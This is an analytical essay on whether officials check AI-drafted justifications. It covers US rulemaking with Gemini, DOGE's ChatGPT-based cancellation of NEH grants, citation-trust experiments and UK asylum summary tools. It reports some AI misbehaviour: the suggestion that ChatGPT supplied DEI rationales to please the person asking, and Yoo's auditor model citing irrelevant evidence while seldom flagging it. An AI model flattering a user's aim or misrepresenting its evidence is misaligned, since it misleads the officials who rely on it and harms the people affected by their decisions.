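The US Transportation Department wants to write rules on a much shorter schedule. In December 2025 it demonstrated a version of Google's Gemini to more than 100 staff, according to ProPublica, an investigative news outlet that reviewed meeting notes and interviewed six employees. At a meeting the next month, Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, said getting a draft rule out of Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes. He wanted rules to go from an idea to a complete draft, ready for review by the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, in 30 days.

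Officials mainly cited speed, since a complex rule can take months or years to write. Zerzan was also interested in volume. "We want good enough," he said, and "We're flooding the zone." Staff who attended the demonstration recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work, and that most of the text in preambles was "word salad" anyway.

The plan may be less advanced than this suggests. One employee recalled that the document Gemini produced at the demonstration seemed to lack the text of the regulation, and two senior technology officials in the administration doubted the department's claim to be leading a wider federal effort. But an employee briefed on the matter said the department had already used AI to draft a still-unpublished aviation rule.

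Thirty days contain about 21 working days. One reviewer checking for five hours a day would need 18 of them for the 90-hour file, so the draft would have to be nearly final by the end of the third day. Any claim that changed after that would need a new check. Two reviewers could finish in nine days, but if the department produced ten such rules a month, it would need nine full-time reviewers.

The presenter expected staff to deal with any hallucinations. One employee took this to mean their job would be to "proofread this machine product". Someone who proofreads without opening the sources can correct the grammar of a sentence about a leak rate, but won't notice that the rate comes from an outdated edition.

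A model can also fill a draft with citations quickly. In *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System*, Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa (2025) tested Asta, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI that writes literature reviews. They asked it ten questions, twice each, in autumn 2025. The 20 reports ranged from about 1,500 to 3,700 words and contained a median of about 76 in-text citations, or roughly one every 32 words. Each report cited about 27 different papers and took two to four minutes to generate.

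At that rate, Asta could produce 300 citations in about 11 minutes. The existence and support checks in the first table would take 60 hours, more than 300 times as long. The study covers one tool and one academic field, so a model drafting a preamble might cite more or less often.

When the researchers repeated a question, Asta often cited different papers. A reviewer who regenerates a draft to fix one bad source may therefore introduce unchecked sources elsewhere.

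The study also contains an error that only a recalculation would catch. It gives the average number of citations in the first round as 78.3, but the ten counts it lists average 74.3. An official who quoted 78.3 would pass a support check because the number appears in the paper, but adding up the counts would reveal the mistake in a minute.

### Verification debt

If drafts arrive faster than staff can check them, an agency has to delay some or use some unchecked. *Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) uses the term "verification debt" for the checking that someone still has to do before relying on a claim, method or result. An unchecked claim counts toward the debt even if it is true. The paper is about scientific research, but the idea also applies to government files.

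An unchecked leak rate does no harm in a draft that everybody knows is provisional, but it can create extra work once other calculations depend on it. For example, someone might use the rate to calculate that the rule prevents 18 leaks a year, use the 18 leaks to calculate a benefit of $54 million, and use the $54 million to reject a cheaper alternative. Checking the rate at the start might have taken ten minutes. If someone finds an error in it after publication, staff have to find and redo every step that depended on it, and companies may already have spent the comment period arguing about the wrong number.

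Suppose an office produces four files a month that each take 90 hours to check, and its reviewers have 200 hours a month for checking. The files need 360 hours, so if the office publishes all four on schedule, 160 hours of checking are left undone each month. After a year, the backlog is 1,920 hours, equivalent to about 21 completely unchecked files. Readers outside the office can't tell which claims nobody checked.

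Page counts are a poor guide to how much checking a document needs. Celik and Al-Hashimi point out that a short answer can contain an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a long summary of familiar material may be easy to assess. In 2025, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency asked ChatGPT whether individual humanities grants counted as diversity programmes, which officials wanted to eliminate. They asked for answers of fewer than 120 characters, according to Government Executive. An official can read such an answer in seconds, but checking it means reading about the project.

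An agency can't aim for zero debt either. Celik and Al-Hashimi accept that trying to verify everything would bring research to a halt. They propose "decision gates", points at which an accountable person must either have the important claims checked or explicitly accept the risk of going ahead without a check. For a rule, sensible gates would be publication of the proposal, submission to the White House and final signature. The agency should check the leak rate before publishing the proposal, but the date of the region's first pipeline could wait.

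### Did anyone read the old records?

One objection to these calculations is that no official ever read a large record in full, even before AI. The 2024 US air standard for fine particles, Caputo's example of an overgrown procedure, attracted 700,000 comments. At one minute each, reading them would take about 11,700 hours, or nearly seven years of full-time work for one person. The rule took three years, so the official who signed it could not have read them all.

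The objection is right about the comments, but an agency doesn't rely on every comment as evidence, and many comments on a controversial rule are copies of the same campaign letter. The facts it does rely on are in the preamble, which ran to 200 pages for the air standard. If the preamble had five data points per page and 100 calculations, existence and support checks would take 200 hours and checking the calculations another 100. That is about two hours a week over three years, so EPA could have checked every data point, whether or not it did. Doing the same work in 30 days would take three people checking full-time.

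AI can also reduce how much people read while drafting. A human drafter usually has to open a source, or at least its abstract, to write a sentence about it. In a large team, no single person has read everything, but someone has looked at most of the sources. Human drafters still make plenty of mistakes, as the 17% error rate in medical journals shows. When a model writes the draft, it may cite sources that nobody at the agency has opened.

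AI drafting also makes it less work to add a claim. A drafter who needs an hour to find and read a study has a good reason to leave out a marginal one. With a model, a drafter can add 50 more citations in almost no time, but the reviewer needs ten more hours to check that the sources exist and support the claims, because a person still opens and reads each cited table at the same speed.

The strongest argument for AI drafting is that the time it saves could be used for checking. If a model saves a team 300 hours of writing, the agency can use 90 of them to check the draft and still finish sooner. But the saving may be smaller. Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, argues that confirming the reasoning in an AI-drafted rule could require about as much human oversight as an ordinary rulemaking. The argument for AI drafting also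 depends on the agency keeping the staff who would do the checking. ProPublica reports that the Transportation Department's workforce of 57,000 has shrunk by nearly 4,000 since President Trump returned to office, with a loss of more than 100 attorneys.

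## Do officials check what AI gives them?

An agency can employ enough reviewers and still sign documents that nobody has checked. It is hard to find out how often this happens, because officials rarely have to explain what they did with a chatbot's answer. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, two government employees had to do so under oath.

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds work in fields such as history, literature and philosophy. In early April 2025, more than 1,400 grantees received letters cancelling awards worth over $100 million in total. Three scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and seven individual grantees sued. Judge Colleen McMahon ruled for them on 7 May 2026 in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*.

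### One question, asked about every grant

In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding work on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice and "gender ideology". NEH staff went through the grants awarded since January 2021 and rated each one's connection to these subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. In March two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, took over the review. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government, managed grants or judged humanities projects.

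Fox wanted more grants to cancel, so he turned to those NEH staff had marked "not applicable". He gave ChatGPT each grant's description with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for a factual answer under 120 characters that began with "Yes." or "No." and briefly explained why. Fox did not define DEI, and he admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term.

The model saw only the short description in NEH's spreadsheet. It did not see the application or anything NEH's staff had written when they assessed it, and Fox and Cavanaugh had not read those documents either. These are some of the grants for which it answered "Yes":

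| Grant | ChatGPT's reason |
|---|---|
| Digitising recordings of Boston Pops concerts from 1958 to 1979 | Sharing cultural heritage promotes diversity, equity and inclusion |
| Restoring a Dutch colonial house in Albany, New York | The work celebrates Dutch colonial architecture and culture |
| A history of how the plastics industry got cities to change their building codes | The industry influenced municipal officials |
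| An edition of the surviving inscribed laws of ancient Rome | The edition contributes to understanding Roman history and law |

Fox put the answers in a spreadsheet column headed "DEI Rationale" and combined them with the staff's ratings to make the final lists. About 1,477 grants were on the cancellation lists, and only about 40 grants awarded under President Biden survived. McMahon found that DOGE had identified 1,057 grants as related to DEI in this way and cancelled them for that reason alone.

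Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chair, received the lists without being told that ChatGPT had written the reasons. He still noticed that some of the reasons made no sense. On 1 April he emailed Fox that NEH had no justification for cancelling a project when the stated reason showed no DEI component. But he added that "it's your decision", and Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. The cancellation letters went out with McDonald's name, which DOGE staff had typed. One version cited the agency's priorities and the president's agenda but did not mention DEI, so a grantee who read it could not have known or disputed what ChatGPT had written.

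### Whose answers were they?

The government argued in court that if anyone had classified grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. McMahon rejected this and called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt and used the answers to justify the cancellations. She pointed out that lawyers caught filing AI-invented citations could make the same excuse, but most accept their punishment.

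She also found no evidence that Fox or Cavanaugh had meaningfully reviewed whether ChatGPT's reasons made sense. Fox called the answers an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government could name one grant that he had kept because he disagreed with a "Yes". If he had overruled ChatGPT on even 1% of the 1,057 grants, there would have been about ten examples.

McMahon ruled that the grant cancellations violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. She did not decide the claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, which courts normally use to review an agency's reasoning. The case therefore doesn't settle how much checking an official must do before relying on AI. Her order permanently bars the government from enforcing the cancellations but doesn't require it to pay the grants immediately. According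 to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, the government appealed on 6 July 2026, and the case was still open in late August.

The government first produced 27 documents as its administrative record, and none of them showed that anyone had used AI. The court learned about ChatGPT only after the judge ordered another search, which produced about 3,700 more documents. Someone who loses a single grant or licence can rarely force that kind of disclosure, so there may well be similar cases that nobody outside the agency knows about.

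### Why nobody checked a single sentence

ChatGPT's reasons were short enough to check. They were about a sentence long, even when they exceeded the prompt's limit (the one about plastics is nearly 180 characters). The source was also easy to find because the spreadsheet had the description and the reason in the same row.

If a reviewer needed one minute to read each description and decide whether the reason followed from it, checking all 1,057 grants would have taken about 18 hours, or a little over a day each for Fox and Cavanaugh. They had three weeks between first meeting NEH's leaders on 12 March and sending most of the letters on 2 April. This quick check would have caught the Boston Pops error. Reading the full applications, at an assumed 30 minutes each, would have taken about 530 hours, or more than three months of full-time work for one person, which was not possible on their schedule.

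More likely, they did not want to find mistakes. Fox testified that this stage was meant to identify additional grants to terminate. A wrong "Yes" added a grant to the list, and checking could only shorten it. Cavanaugh said DOGE tried to move fast so that government employees couldn't stall, and that he and Fox used "pressure tactics". Fox told McDonald that pressure was coming "from the top", but Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had put no such pressure on them.

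This makes the case weaker evidence of automation bias than it first appears. Fox accepted the model's answers too easily, but he might have accepted the same answers from a junior colleague, because they were the ones he wanted. When lawyers later went through individual grants with him, he defended some of the classifications, including the one for a documentary about Jewish women's slave labour in the Holocaust.

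The wording of the question is enough to explain many of the answers, because almost any project about people relates "at all" to diversity or inclusion if nobody has defined the terms. It is also possible, as McMahon suggested, that ChatGPT inferred from the repeated requests that Fox was looking for reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them to please him.

McDonald's reaction is more encouraging. He knew the field and had no target to meet, and he could tell from the reasons alone that some were bad. When lawyers showed him more examples, he agreed that one mischaracterised the grant, a project to digitise old medical books with movable flaps. NEH had someone who could check the answers, but DOGE did not let him change the result.

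### Do citations encourage people to check?

Fox's reasons cited no outside sources. The justifications that regulators receive usually do, and the citations might prompt a reader to check them. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested how people respond to citations.

In March 2024, the researchers recruited 303 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person asked ChatGPT ten questions of their choice and got answers of up to three sentences. The researchers randomly assigned people to see zero, one or five citations with every answer. Among those who saw citations, some got "valid" ones and others got random ones, taken from answers to earlier participants' questions. After each answer, people rated their trust in it from 1 to 10.

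To produce the valid citations, the researchers generated an answer first, then ran a web search on its text and attached the top results. These citations were therefore not the sources of the answers.

| Citations shown | Average trust | People who checked at least one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.73 | – |
| One | 8.10 | 24 of 96 |
| Five | 8.17 | 59 of 101 |

People trusted answers with citations about 0.4 points more than answers without them. Trust did not differ significantly between answers with one citation and answers with five. So even one footnote may make a paragraph look well supported to a regulator, and adding more may not make it look much better.

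The experiment gives good evidence that citations increase trust but only weak evidence that random ones do, although the paper's abstract presents the increase as holding even for random citations. In the statistical model, valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones scored 0.27 points lower than valid ones, which puts random citations only about 0.13 points ahead of no citations. The ratings varied so much that a gap this small could easily be chance. When people looked at a random citation, their average rating was 7.55, slightly below the average for answers without citations, though this difference was not significant either.

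People checked citations in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or just under 10%. More than half of the people who saw citations never checked any. Moving the mouse over a citation number, which displayed the web address, counted as a check. Nobody had to open the page, so a check didn't require confirming that the source existed, let alone that it supported the answer.

People who checked more tended to trust the answers less. Ding and colleagues expected this because they treat trust as a willingness not to monitor someone, but their data show only a correlation. Sceptical people probably check more often, and people who check probably also become more sceptical when they see an odd-looking web address.

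More worryingly, a few spot checks may not put readers on their guard. People who checked a random citation, which had nothing to do with their question, did not trust the chatbot's next answers any less. Perhaps they didn't notice that it was irrelevant, or treated it as a one-off. An auditor who finds one irrelevant source in a file should become suspicious of the rest.

An official who looked at the same share of a file with 300 data points would look at about 29. If those were chosen at random, they would include only two or three of the 24 serious errors expected at the medical-journal rate.

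Officials may check more than these participants did, because they have legal duties and a reputation to lose, while the participants earned two dollars and often asked about things that didn't matter to them. But officials may also check less, because opening a report and finding the right table takes far longer than moving a mouse. Ding and colleagues acknowledge earlier research in which higher trust did not always make people rely more on a system, so trust ratings are an imperfect guide too.

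The experiment was also too short to test the warning from New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation that automation bias grows as people get used to a system. Checking did not decline over the ten questions, but most people finished in about 17 minutes.

Neither the lawsuit nor the experiment shows how career civil servants normally handle AI output. Fox and Cavanaugh were political appointees trying to cut spending, and the participants in the experiment were members of the public. In both cases, checking was quick and people mostly didn't do it. The specialists in the *DeepFact* study, who had a financial reason to be careful, did check and still missed many errors. An agency therefore has to get its reviewers to open the sources, and even then it cannot assume they will notice what is wrong.

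### When signing is the sensible choice

Niu (2026) argues in *The Chancellor Trap* that an official who doesn't check may be acting rationally rather than lazily. If approving a polished draft takes less effort than reconstructing the evidence behind it, officials will come to depend on the draft. They keep the formal right to decide, but whoever selects the documents and writes the first version gains much of the real power.

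Niu takes the idea from imperial China, where emperors could not read every report from a huge territory. Tang emperors began using palace eunuchs to send military orders because the regular civil service was thorough but slow. Over time, these messengers gained the power to put some reports in front of the emperor and hold others back, so they could influence his decisions without forging anything. A search tool that picks ten studies out of a thousand for an official has a similar influence.

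In the pipeline example, checking the file takes 90 hours. Suppose the signing official expects a 5% chance that an outsider will find a serious error, and thinks dealing with the consequences would take 200 hours. Signing without a check would then take up an average of 10 hours of the official's time (5% of 200), so a busy official who considers only their own time will skip the check.

The public has more at stake. If the true leak rate is 1.1, the rule costs $7 million a year more than it saves. The $9,000 check would pay for itself within a year if it had a 1 in 780 chance of finding that error and stopping the rule. The check is therefore well worth its cost to the public, but officials have little to gain from it because they do the extra work and don't pay for the leaks or the inspections.

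The official's answer would change if getting caught were more likely or had worse consequences, or if checking took less time. If the official could test the claims that matter in five hours instead of 90, checking would save more time than it took, provided that it removed most of the expected 10 hours of trouble.

An official's chance of being caught for not checking AI output probably varies a lot between decisions. Reporters went through the US children's health report within a week because a famous politician had commissioned it. A decision to refuse a small business a licence may never be checked by anyone else. Officials therefore have the most incentive to skip the check in routine cases, where the person affected is also least able to find the mistake.

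Niu offers some statistical support for the wider theory. In a comparison of countries from 2016 to 2024, those with more capable and more digital governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI sectors. Efficient bureaucracies may deal with their failures quietly, or they may simply have fewer of them, and we can't tell which from the data. Niu calls the exercise a "plausibility probe", which seems right.

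The incentive argument also leaves out people who check because they think it's their job. The interviewee who used AI as an index to comment letters then opened each letter, so reading the source was already part of the work. But an agency that relies on conscientious staff should expect them to check less when deadlines get shorter.

### Officials have always signed other people's work

A senior official might reply that none of this is new. Ministers and agency heads usually sign papers their staff wrote without opening the sources, and this is generally accepted. The history Niu describes supports the point, since the emperors' messengers were human.

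At NEH, for example, outside experts normally review an application, staff make a recommendation, and a council of 26 private citizens advises the chair, who makes the final decision. Adam Wolfson, who had served as acting chair, testified that chairs accepted the council's recommendations more than 90% of the time because they trusted the peer review.

A low rate of disagreement does not prove that checking has failed, because the recommendations may have been checked earlier. A chair who approves nine out of ten recommendations can reasonably rely on the several people who know the subject and have already assessed the application. In Fox's review, however, the earlier step was a model reading a short description, and the people who received its answers did not scrutinize them further.

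Signing officials can't verify everything themselves, so they trust staff memos. That trust depends on things an AI draft may not have.

An official who wonders where the leak rate of 1.8 came from can call the analyst who wrote the memo. The analyst may remember that table 6 was confusing, or admit copying the figure from an older memo. An official can ask a model too, but can't rely on its explanation. In the NEH case, lawyers could question Fox for hours, but he couldn't tell them what "DEI" meant in ChatGPT's answers. McDonald, whose name was on the letters though he signed nothing himself, couldn't explain why some grants survived and others didn't.

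One advantage of AI is that a saved prompt and its output stay the same, while people forget their reasons or improve them afterwards. The judge could read ChatGPT's reason for each grant, word for word, in Fox's spreadsheet. She would have learned much less if he had skimmed the descriptions and decided in his head. This only helps if the agency keeps the files and hands them over, which in this case took a court order.

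An analyst who invents a study risks their job and reputation, so they have a reason to get it right before anyone checks. A model has no career to lose, but the person using it does and can be punished for its mistakes, as courts have shown by fining lawyers for invented citations. The threat of punishment doesn't always work, since those lawyers evidently took the risk, and it works even less well when nobody knows who used the tool. The letters cancelling grants carried McDonald's name, which directed grantees' complaints to someone who had objected to some of the cancellations and hadn't written the letters.

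Several analysts working on a file will make different errors, so one may catch what another missed. Suppose 24 data points are seriously wrong and each reviewer catches half, so the first leaves 12 errors. A second reviewer whose mistakes are independent of the first's would reduce that to 6, but one with exactly the same blind spots would leave all 12. Two runs of the same model are probably closer to the second case, as are two officials who both rely on its summary.

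A single prompt applied to hundreds of grants can repeat one misunderstanding hundreds of times. McMahon noted that descriptions with general references to "history", "culture" or "identity" frequently got a "Yes". Ten people sorting the same grants would have disagreed about many of them, and a manager would have seen from the disagreements that the instructions were too vague. Human errors aren't fully independent either, since colleagues read the same journals, copy from the same old memos and want to please the same boss.

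NEH staff had already marked the grants in Fox's review "not applicable". Each "Yes" from ChatGPT contradicted one of those ratings, and there is no evidence that Fox or Cavanaugh checked which was right.

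## What makes a justification auditable rather than merely long?

A reviewer can judge whether a justification is auditable before finding out whether any of it is true. It depends on what the drafters have put in the file:

- Every claim has a locator.
- The file contains a copy of each source as it was when the drafter used it. Web pages and registers change, and without a copy nobody can tell later whether the drafter misread a number or the publisher updated it.
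- The drafters have marked the decisive claims. For a number, they give the value at which the decision would change.
- The file contains the inputs and formulas behind each calculation as well as the result, so that someone else can run it again.
- The drafters list the evidence against the decision and the evidence they set aside, with a reason for each exclusion.
- They say how uncertain the important figures are.
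- They name the person who answers for each claim.

A justification can meet or fail these criteria whatever its length or number of sources. A one-page letter can fail all of them. Auditors at the US Government Accountability Office link each sentence of a report to its evidence, even though many of their reports run to dozens of pages.

### One refusal, written twice

In the following example, the river, the farm and all the sources are invented. A water authority refuses to let a farm pump water from the River Marle in summer. Its justification could look like this:

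> The Authority refuses the application. The Marle is an important salmon river, as Hobb's 2011 study and the River Trust's 2018 review confirm. The National River Survey, the Basin Plan and Dunn's 2021 article describe growing pressure on its summer flow. According to the Survey, the low summer flow at the site is 12,000 cubic metres a day, and according to Hobb's study and the Basin Plan, 10,000 must stay in the river. Given the permit register and the application, too little water remains. Okoro's 2022 report and Dunn's article document lasting damage to similar rivers.

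The paragraph has 12 citations to eight documents and looks thorough. But it doesn't say how much water other permit holders take or how much the farm wants, so a reader can't tell whether the refusal follows. Here is the same decision as a claim table, with all volumes in cubic metres a day:

| Claim | Locator, linked to a saved copy | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Low summer flow is 12,000, give or take 5% | River Survey, p. 44, table 3, row 7 | Decisive: at 12,400 or more, the farm gets its permit |
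| 10,000 must stay in the river | Basin Plan, p. 12, rule 4 | Decisive: permit at 9,600 or less |
| Existing permits take 1,500 | Permit register on 3 March, lines 2–6 | Decisive: permit at 1,100 or less |
| The farm wants 900 | Application, p. 2 | Decisive: permit at 500 or less |
| 12,000 − 10,000 − 1,500 leaves 500, which is less than 900 | Worksheet | Decisive |
| Against: the farm's consultant measured a low flow of 12,600 in 2025 | Application, annex B, p. 3 | Would reverse the decision; excluded because 2025 was a wet summer |
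| Salmon spawn downstream | River Trust review, p. 9 | Background |

A line under the table names the hydrologist who checked the figures and the official who signed.

The two versions can be compared by counting the steps a reviewer takes to check each one, where a step is opening a document, finding a passage, comparing it with the claim or doing a sum. The paragraph takes 34 steps: opening eight documents, finding 12 passages, making 12 comparisons and doing two sums (adding up the existing permits and subtracting to see what is left). In the table, each link opens the saved copy at the right place, so opening and finding become one step. The table therefore takes 14 steps: six links to open and six comparisons for the six rows with sources, plus the two sums. A reviewer who skips the salmon row needs 12.

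Most of the saving comes from the table having six fewer citations, which removes 12 steps. Adding locators to the paragraph would remove the other eight, cutting it from 34 steps to 26. The drafter dropped seven citations that only repeated another source or made a general point about rivers, and added one for the consultant's measurement. A reviewer of the paragraph might never see that measurement unless they kept reading the application after finding the amount requested.

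The table also makes the weak points easier to see. With an error of 5% either way, the true flow could be anywhere from 11,400 to 12,600, so the farm may be entitled to its water. The decision also depends on the claim that 2025 was a wet summer, but the authority gives no source for it, and the farmer could challenge that in one sentence. Both versions may be equally wrong about the river, but only the table gives the farmer a practical way to check.

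The count leaves out the drafter's work of looking up page numbers, saving copies and calculating thresholds. This takes little time for a drafter who already has the source open. If a model wrote the draft and nobody opened the sources, filling in the table may take hours, but someone should have done that checking anyway. A model could also fill in the locators. It would get some wrong, but a reviewer who opens page 44 and finds no table 3 will notice the error immediately.

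In a larger file, marking the decisive claims saves much more time. Suppose 30 of 300 data points are decisive. At the times assumed in the 90-hour budget, existence and support checks take six hours for those 30, compared with 60 for all 300, so even a busy official has a reason to do them. However, the drafters may leave a weak but decisive claim unmarked, by mistake or on purpose, so the reviewer should also change a few of the "background" claims and see whether the result changes.

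### More citations, no better evidence

The number of citations does not work as a measure of quality. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) ran an experiment that kept the task the same and changed only the evidence.

Yoo took 60 passages from 11 AI policy documents, including the European Union's AI Act and Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms. A language model, acting as auditor, wrote a structured report on each passage. It had to identify the obligations and who owed them, quote the relevant words, cite items from a package of evidence and state its confidence.

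Each passage appeared in ten different packages, one at a time, which produced 600 reports. One package contained only the passage and the instructions. The baseline package added "surface evidence", up to five sentences that a program picked from the passage by counting words such as "obligation" and "risk".

Most of the other packages contained "internal evidence", meaning readings taken from inside a second language model as it processed the passage. For example, researchers can label a pattern of activity in a model "transparency". Five packages each had one kind of reading, one combined four kinds, and a hybrid added the surface evidence to the combined readings. The last package, a control, contained combined readings from a different passage, and Yoo did not tell the auditor model about the swap.

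Five reviewers wrote reference answers from the passages before seeing any reports. They then scored 240 reports, covering four of the ten packages, on a scale of 1 to 5. Higher scores are better, except for misuse of evidence, where lower is better.

| Evidence supplied | Items cited per report | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Usefulness | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface (baseline) | 3.87 | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
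| Internal | 10.13 | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Surface and internal | – | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal, from the wrong passage | 9.65 | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

With internal evidence, the model cited more than two and a half times as many items as in the baseline, but its conclusions were no more correct and it tied them less well to the passage. It cited almost as many items when the internal evidence came from the wrong passage. Part of the increase occurred because the internal package had about 20 items to cite and the baseline had about three. Still, a reader who judged the reports by how many items they cited would have ranked the ones with irrelevant evidence far above the baseline.

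In 39 of the 60 reports with the wrong evidence, reviewers scored the conclusion 4 out of 5 for correctness and gave the worst possible score for misuse. The model could work out the conclusion from the passage itself, but cited unrelated evidence. Only 3 of the 39 reports warned that the evidence was weak. One report was about a Chinese rule requiring inspectors to keep what they learn confidential and departments to handle complaints. It got part of the confidentiality duty right, but cited evidence about transparency from another passage.

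Yoo's software also checked that every cited item was in the package. Reports with the wrong evidence could fully pass this test, just as a real but irrelevant study passes a check that it exists. Checking whether the evidence supports the conclusion would reveal the problem, but an official who already agrees with the conclusion has little reason to do so.

Even readings from the right passage were probably poor evidence. In a separate test, Yoo looked for the parts of the second model that affected its answers to simple questions about whether a rule was binding. The main run found an effect in only two of 26 layers, and the effect vanished when the wording of the prompt changed. Yet a plain-English label seems to have been enough for the auditor model to cite a reading. In the combined package, it cited 93% of the readings with such labels, against 3% of those that recorded how a model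 reacted when researchers pushed its internal state in one direction.

The main limitation is that both models were small. The auditor was Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, and the model it examined was Gemma 2 with 2 billion. The models that agencies can buy in late 2026 are far more capable and might well detect that the evidence belonged to another passage. Yoo tried only one auditor model and did not test whether people would make the same mistake.

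The scores are also less reliable than the table suggests. On a subset of 20 passages, two reviewers gave a report the same correctness score only 48% of the time, though they were within one point 91% of the time. The figure of 39 depends on whether a report got a 3 or a 4, so other reviewers could have produced a noticeably different number. The two reviewers agreed much better on misuse.

Some of the scores are also oddly regular. In the baseline, 19 reports got a 4 and 41 got a 5 for correctness, and the counts for usefulness are identical. With the wrong evidence, the usefulness scores have the same distribution as the correctness scores, but one point lower. The reviewers may have derived one score from the other instead of judging them separately.

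### Two tools for asylum caseworkers

In 2024 Britain's interior ministry tried out two AI tools on real asylum claims. One gave caseworkers references to its sources and the other did not. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes both pilots:

| | Summary tool | Policy search tool |
|---|---|---|
| What it does | Summarises the transcript of the asylum interview | Finds and summarises official notes on the claimant's country |
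| References | None | Yes, and users must open the full document |
| Dates in 2024 | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| Caseworkers using it | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Comparison group | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged, with and without the tool | 334 and 95 | 270 and 214 |
| Survey responses | 26 (43%), then 6 (13%, not analysed) | 39 (78%) |
| Interviews with users | 11 | 10 |
| Time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

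Caseworkers saved 23 minutes, or 32%, when reviewing a transcript, so the average review time must have fallen from about 72 minutes to 49. But technical specialists had read every summary before the caseworkers saw it and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. The 23-minute saving does not account for the time the specialists spent on this. Transcripts can exceed 50 pages, and if a specialist needed 23 minutes to compare a summary with one, the ministry saved no time.

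Some caseworkers said they saved little time because the summaries had no references. The designers had left these out to keep the pilot technically simple. Caseworkers who doubted a sentence had to search the transcript for it or take it on trust. In the survey, 77% said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but 23% were not fully confident in the information.

The policy search tool saved more time even though its users had to open the source, which suggests that an AI tool can save time without replacing the document. This doesn't prove that references caused the larger saving, because the tools did different jobs in different offices. Caseworkers also reported their own times, and the ministry chose whichever offices were available rather than a representative sample. The tool without references may even have been more popular, since 65% of its 26 respondents wanted to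 keep using it, against 54% of the 39 for policy search. With so few respondents, this difference could easily be chance.

For both tools, quality reviewers approved similar proportions of decisions made with and without AI. The evaluation doesn't report how many decisions they reviewed, and it notes that the pilots were small. The pilots could easily have missed a modest fall in quality.

All asylum decision-makers have had the policy search tool since July 2025 and the summary tool since April 2026, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*. The group campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, but it took its information from ministers' answers and replies to freedom of information requests.

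Those replies include results from live use. Illingworth (2026) reports in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that the ministry's specialists checked 203 summaries after the rollout and failed 45 of them, or 22%. They then gave 56 summaries a second review, and 30 failed, about 15% of the whole sample. If the sample was random, the true rate is probably between 10% and 20%, so live summaries seem to be somewhat worse than the pilot's 9%.

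The comparison is difficult because the criteria changed. In the pilot, missing information was a reason to remove a summary. In live use, according to Illingworth, a summary fails only if specialists consider it useless for getting to know the case or give it a low score for factual consistency. They also score whether it left out the most important facts, but a low score on that can't fail it. A summary could therefore omit the central event of someone's claim and still pass.

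Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* estimates that specialists checked about 0.3% of summaries. This assumes 70,000 cases in four months, based on the average monthly caseload. The ministry hasn't disclosed how many summaries the tool produced, so the real share may be higher. A minister confirmed in August that testing of the policy search tool had stopped.

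The government's main defence is that nobody decides a claim from a summary. In *Asylum*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, Norris (2026) says that decision-makers must read all the evidence and case notes before deciding. Illingworth objects that the 23 minutes saved came from the time spent on transcripts, so the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. This slightly overstates the problem, because a caseworker who knows what a claim is about can read the transcript faster. But nobody has published evidence of how much of the transcripts caseworkers still read.

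A legal opinion commissioned by Open Rights Group criticised the lack of any safeguard requiring caseworkers to compare the AI's output with the original, the Electronic Immigration Network reported. Many caseworkers also have little experience to help them notice when something is missing. The Network cites an inspection that found annual turnover of 42.2% among decision-makers and that those who left had typically stayed only about 11 months.

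The claimant would be the best person to spot an omission, but can't see the summary. Outsiders also have trouble checking the tools. In ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), the UK's information regulator let the ministry withhold information about how it had evaluated the pilots. However, Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) reports that the ministry has promised to publish updated evaluations and that the borders inspectorate is considering an investigation.

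### How volume defeats oversight

Appeal courts in the United States limit the length, margins and font size of lawyers' briefs. But when a federal agency makes a rule, anyone can send it as many pages as they like, and the agency has to consider them all. Wagner (2010) argues in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* that the sheer volume stops people from overseeing the decision.

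Companies and agencies both have good reasons to write too much. A company that leaves an objection out of its comments usually can't raise it in court later, and courts tend to disregard vague comments, so its lawyers include every objection with full documentation. The agency may lose in court if it fails to answer one of them, but Wagner found no case of a court rejecting a rule because its preamble was too long or too hard to follow, although the statute asks for a concise one. An agency also can't predict how strict its judges will be, so it prepares for strict ones. Even for minor rules, EPA typically wrote more than 100 pages of replies to comments.

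As the file grows, the groups with the least money drop out. They can't afford experts to read it, and they have trouble explaining to donors why an obscure technical dispute matters. The agency then hears mainly from one side, and nobody outside tests the facts that suit that side. Wagner calls this "information capture" and points out that it can happen unintentionally. Some people may also do it deliberately, because a huge file can wear out an agency's staff, a company's opponents and even the judges.

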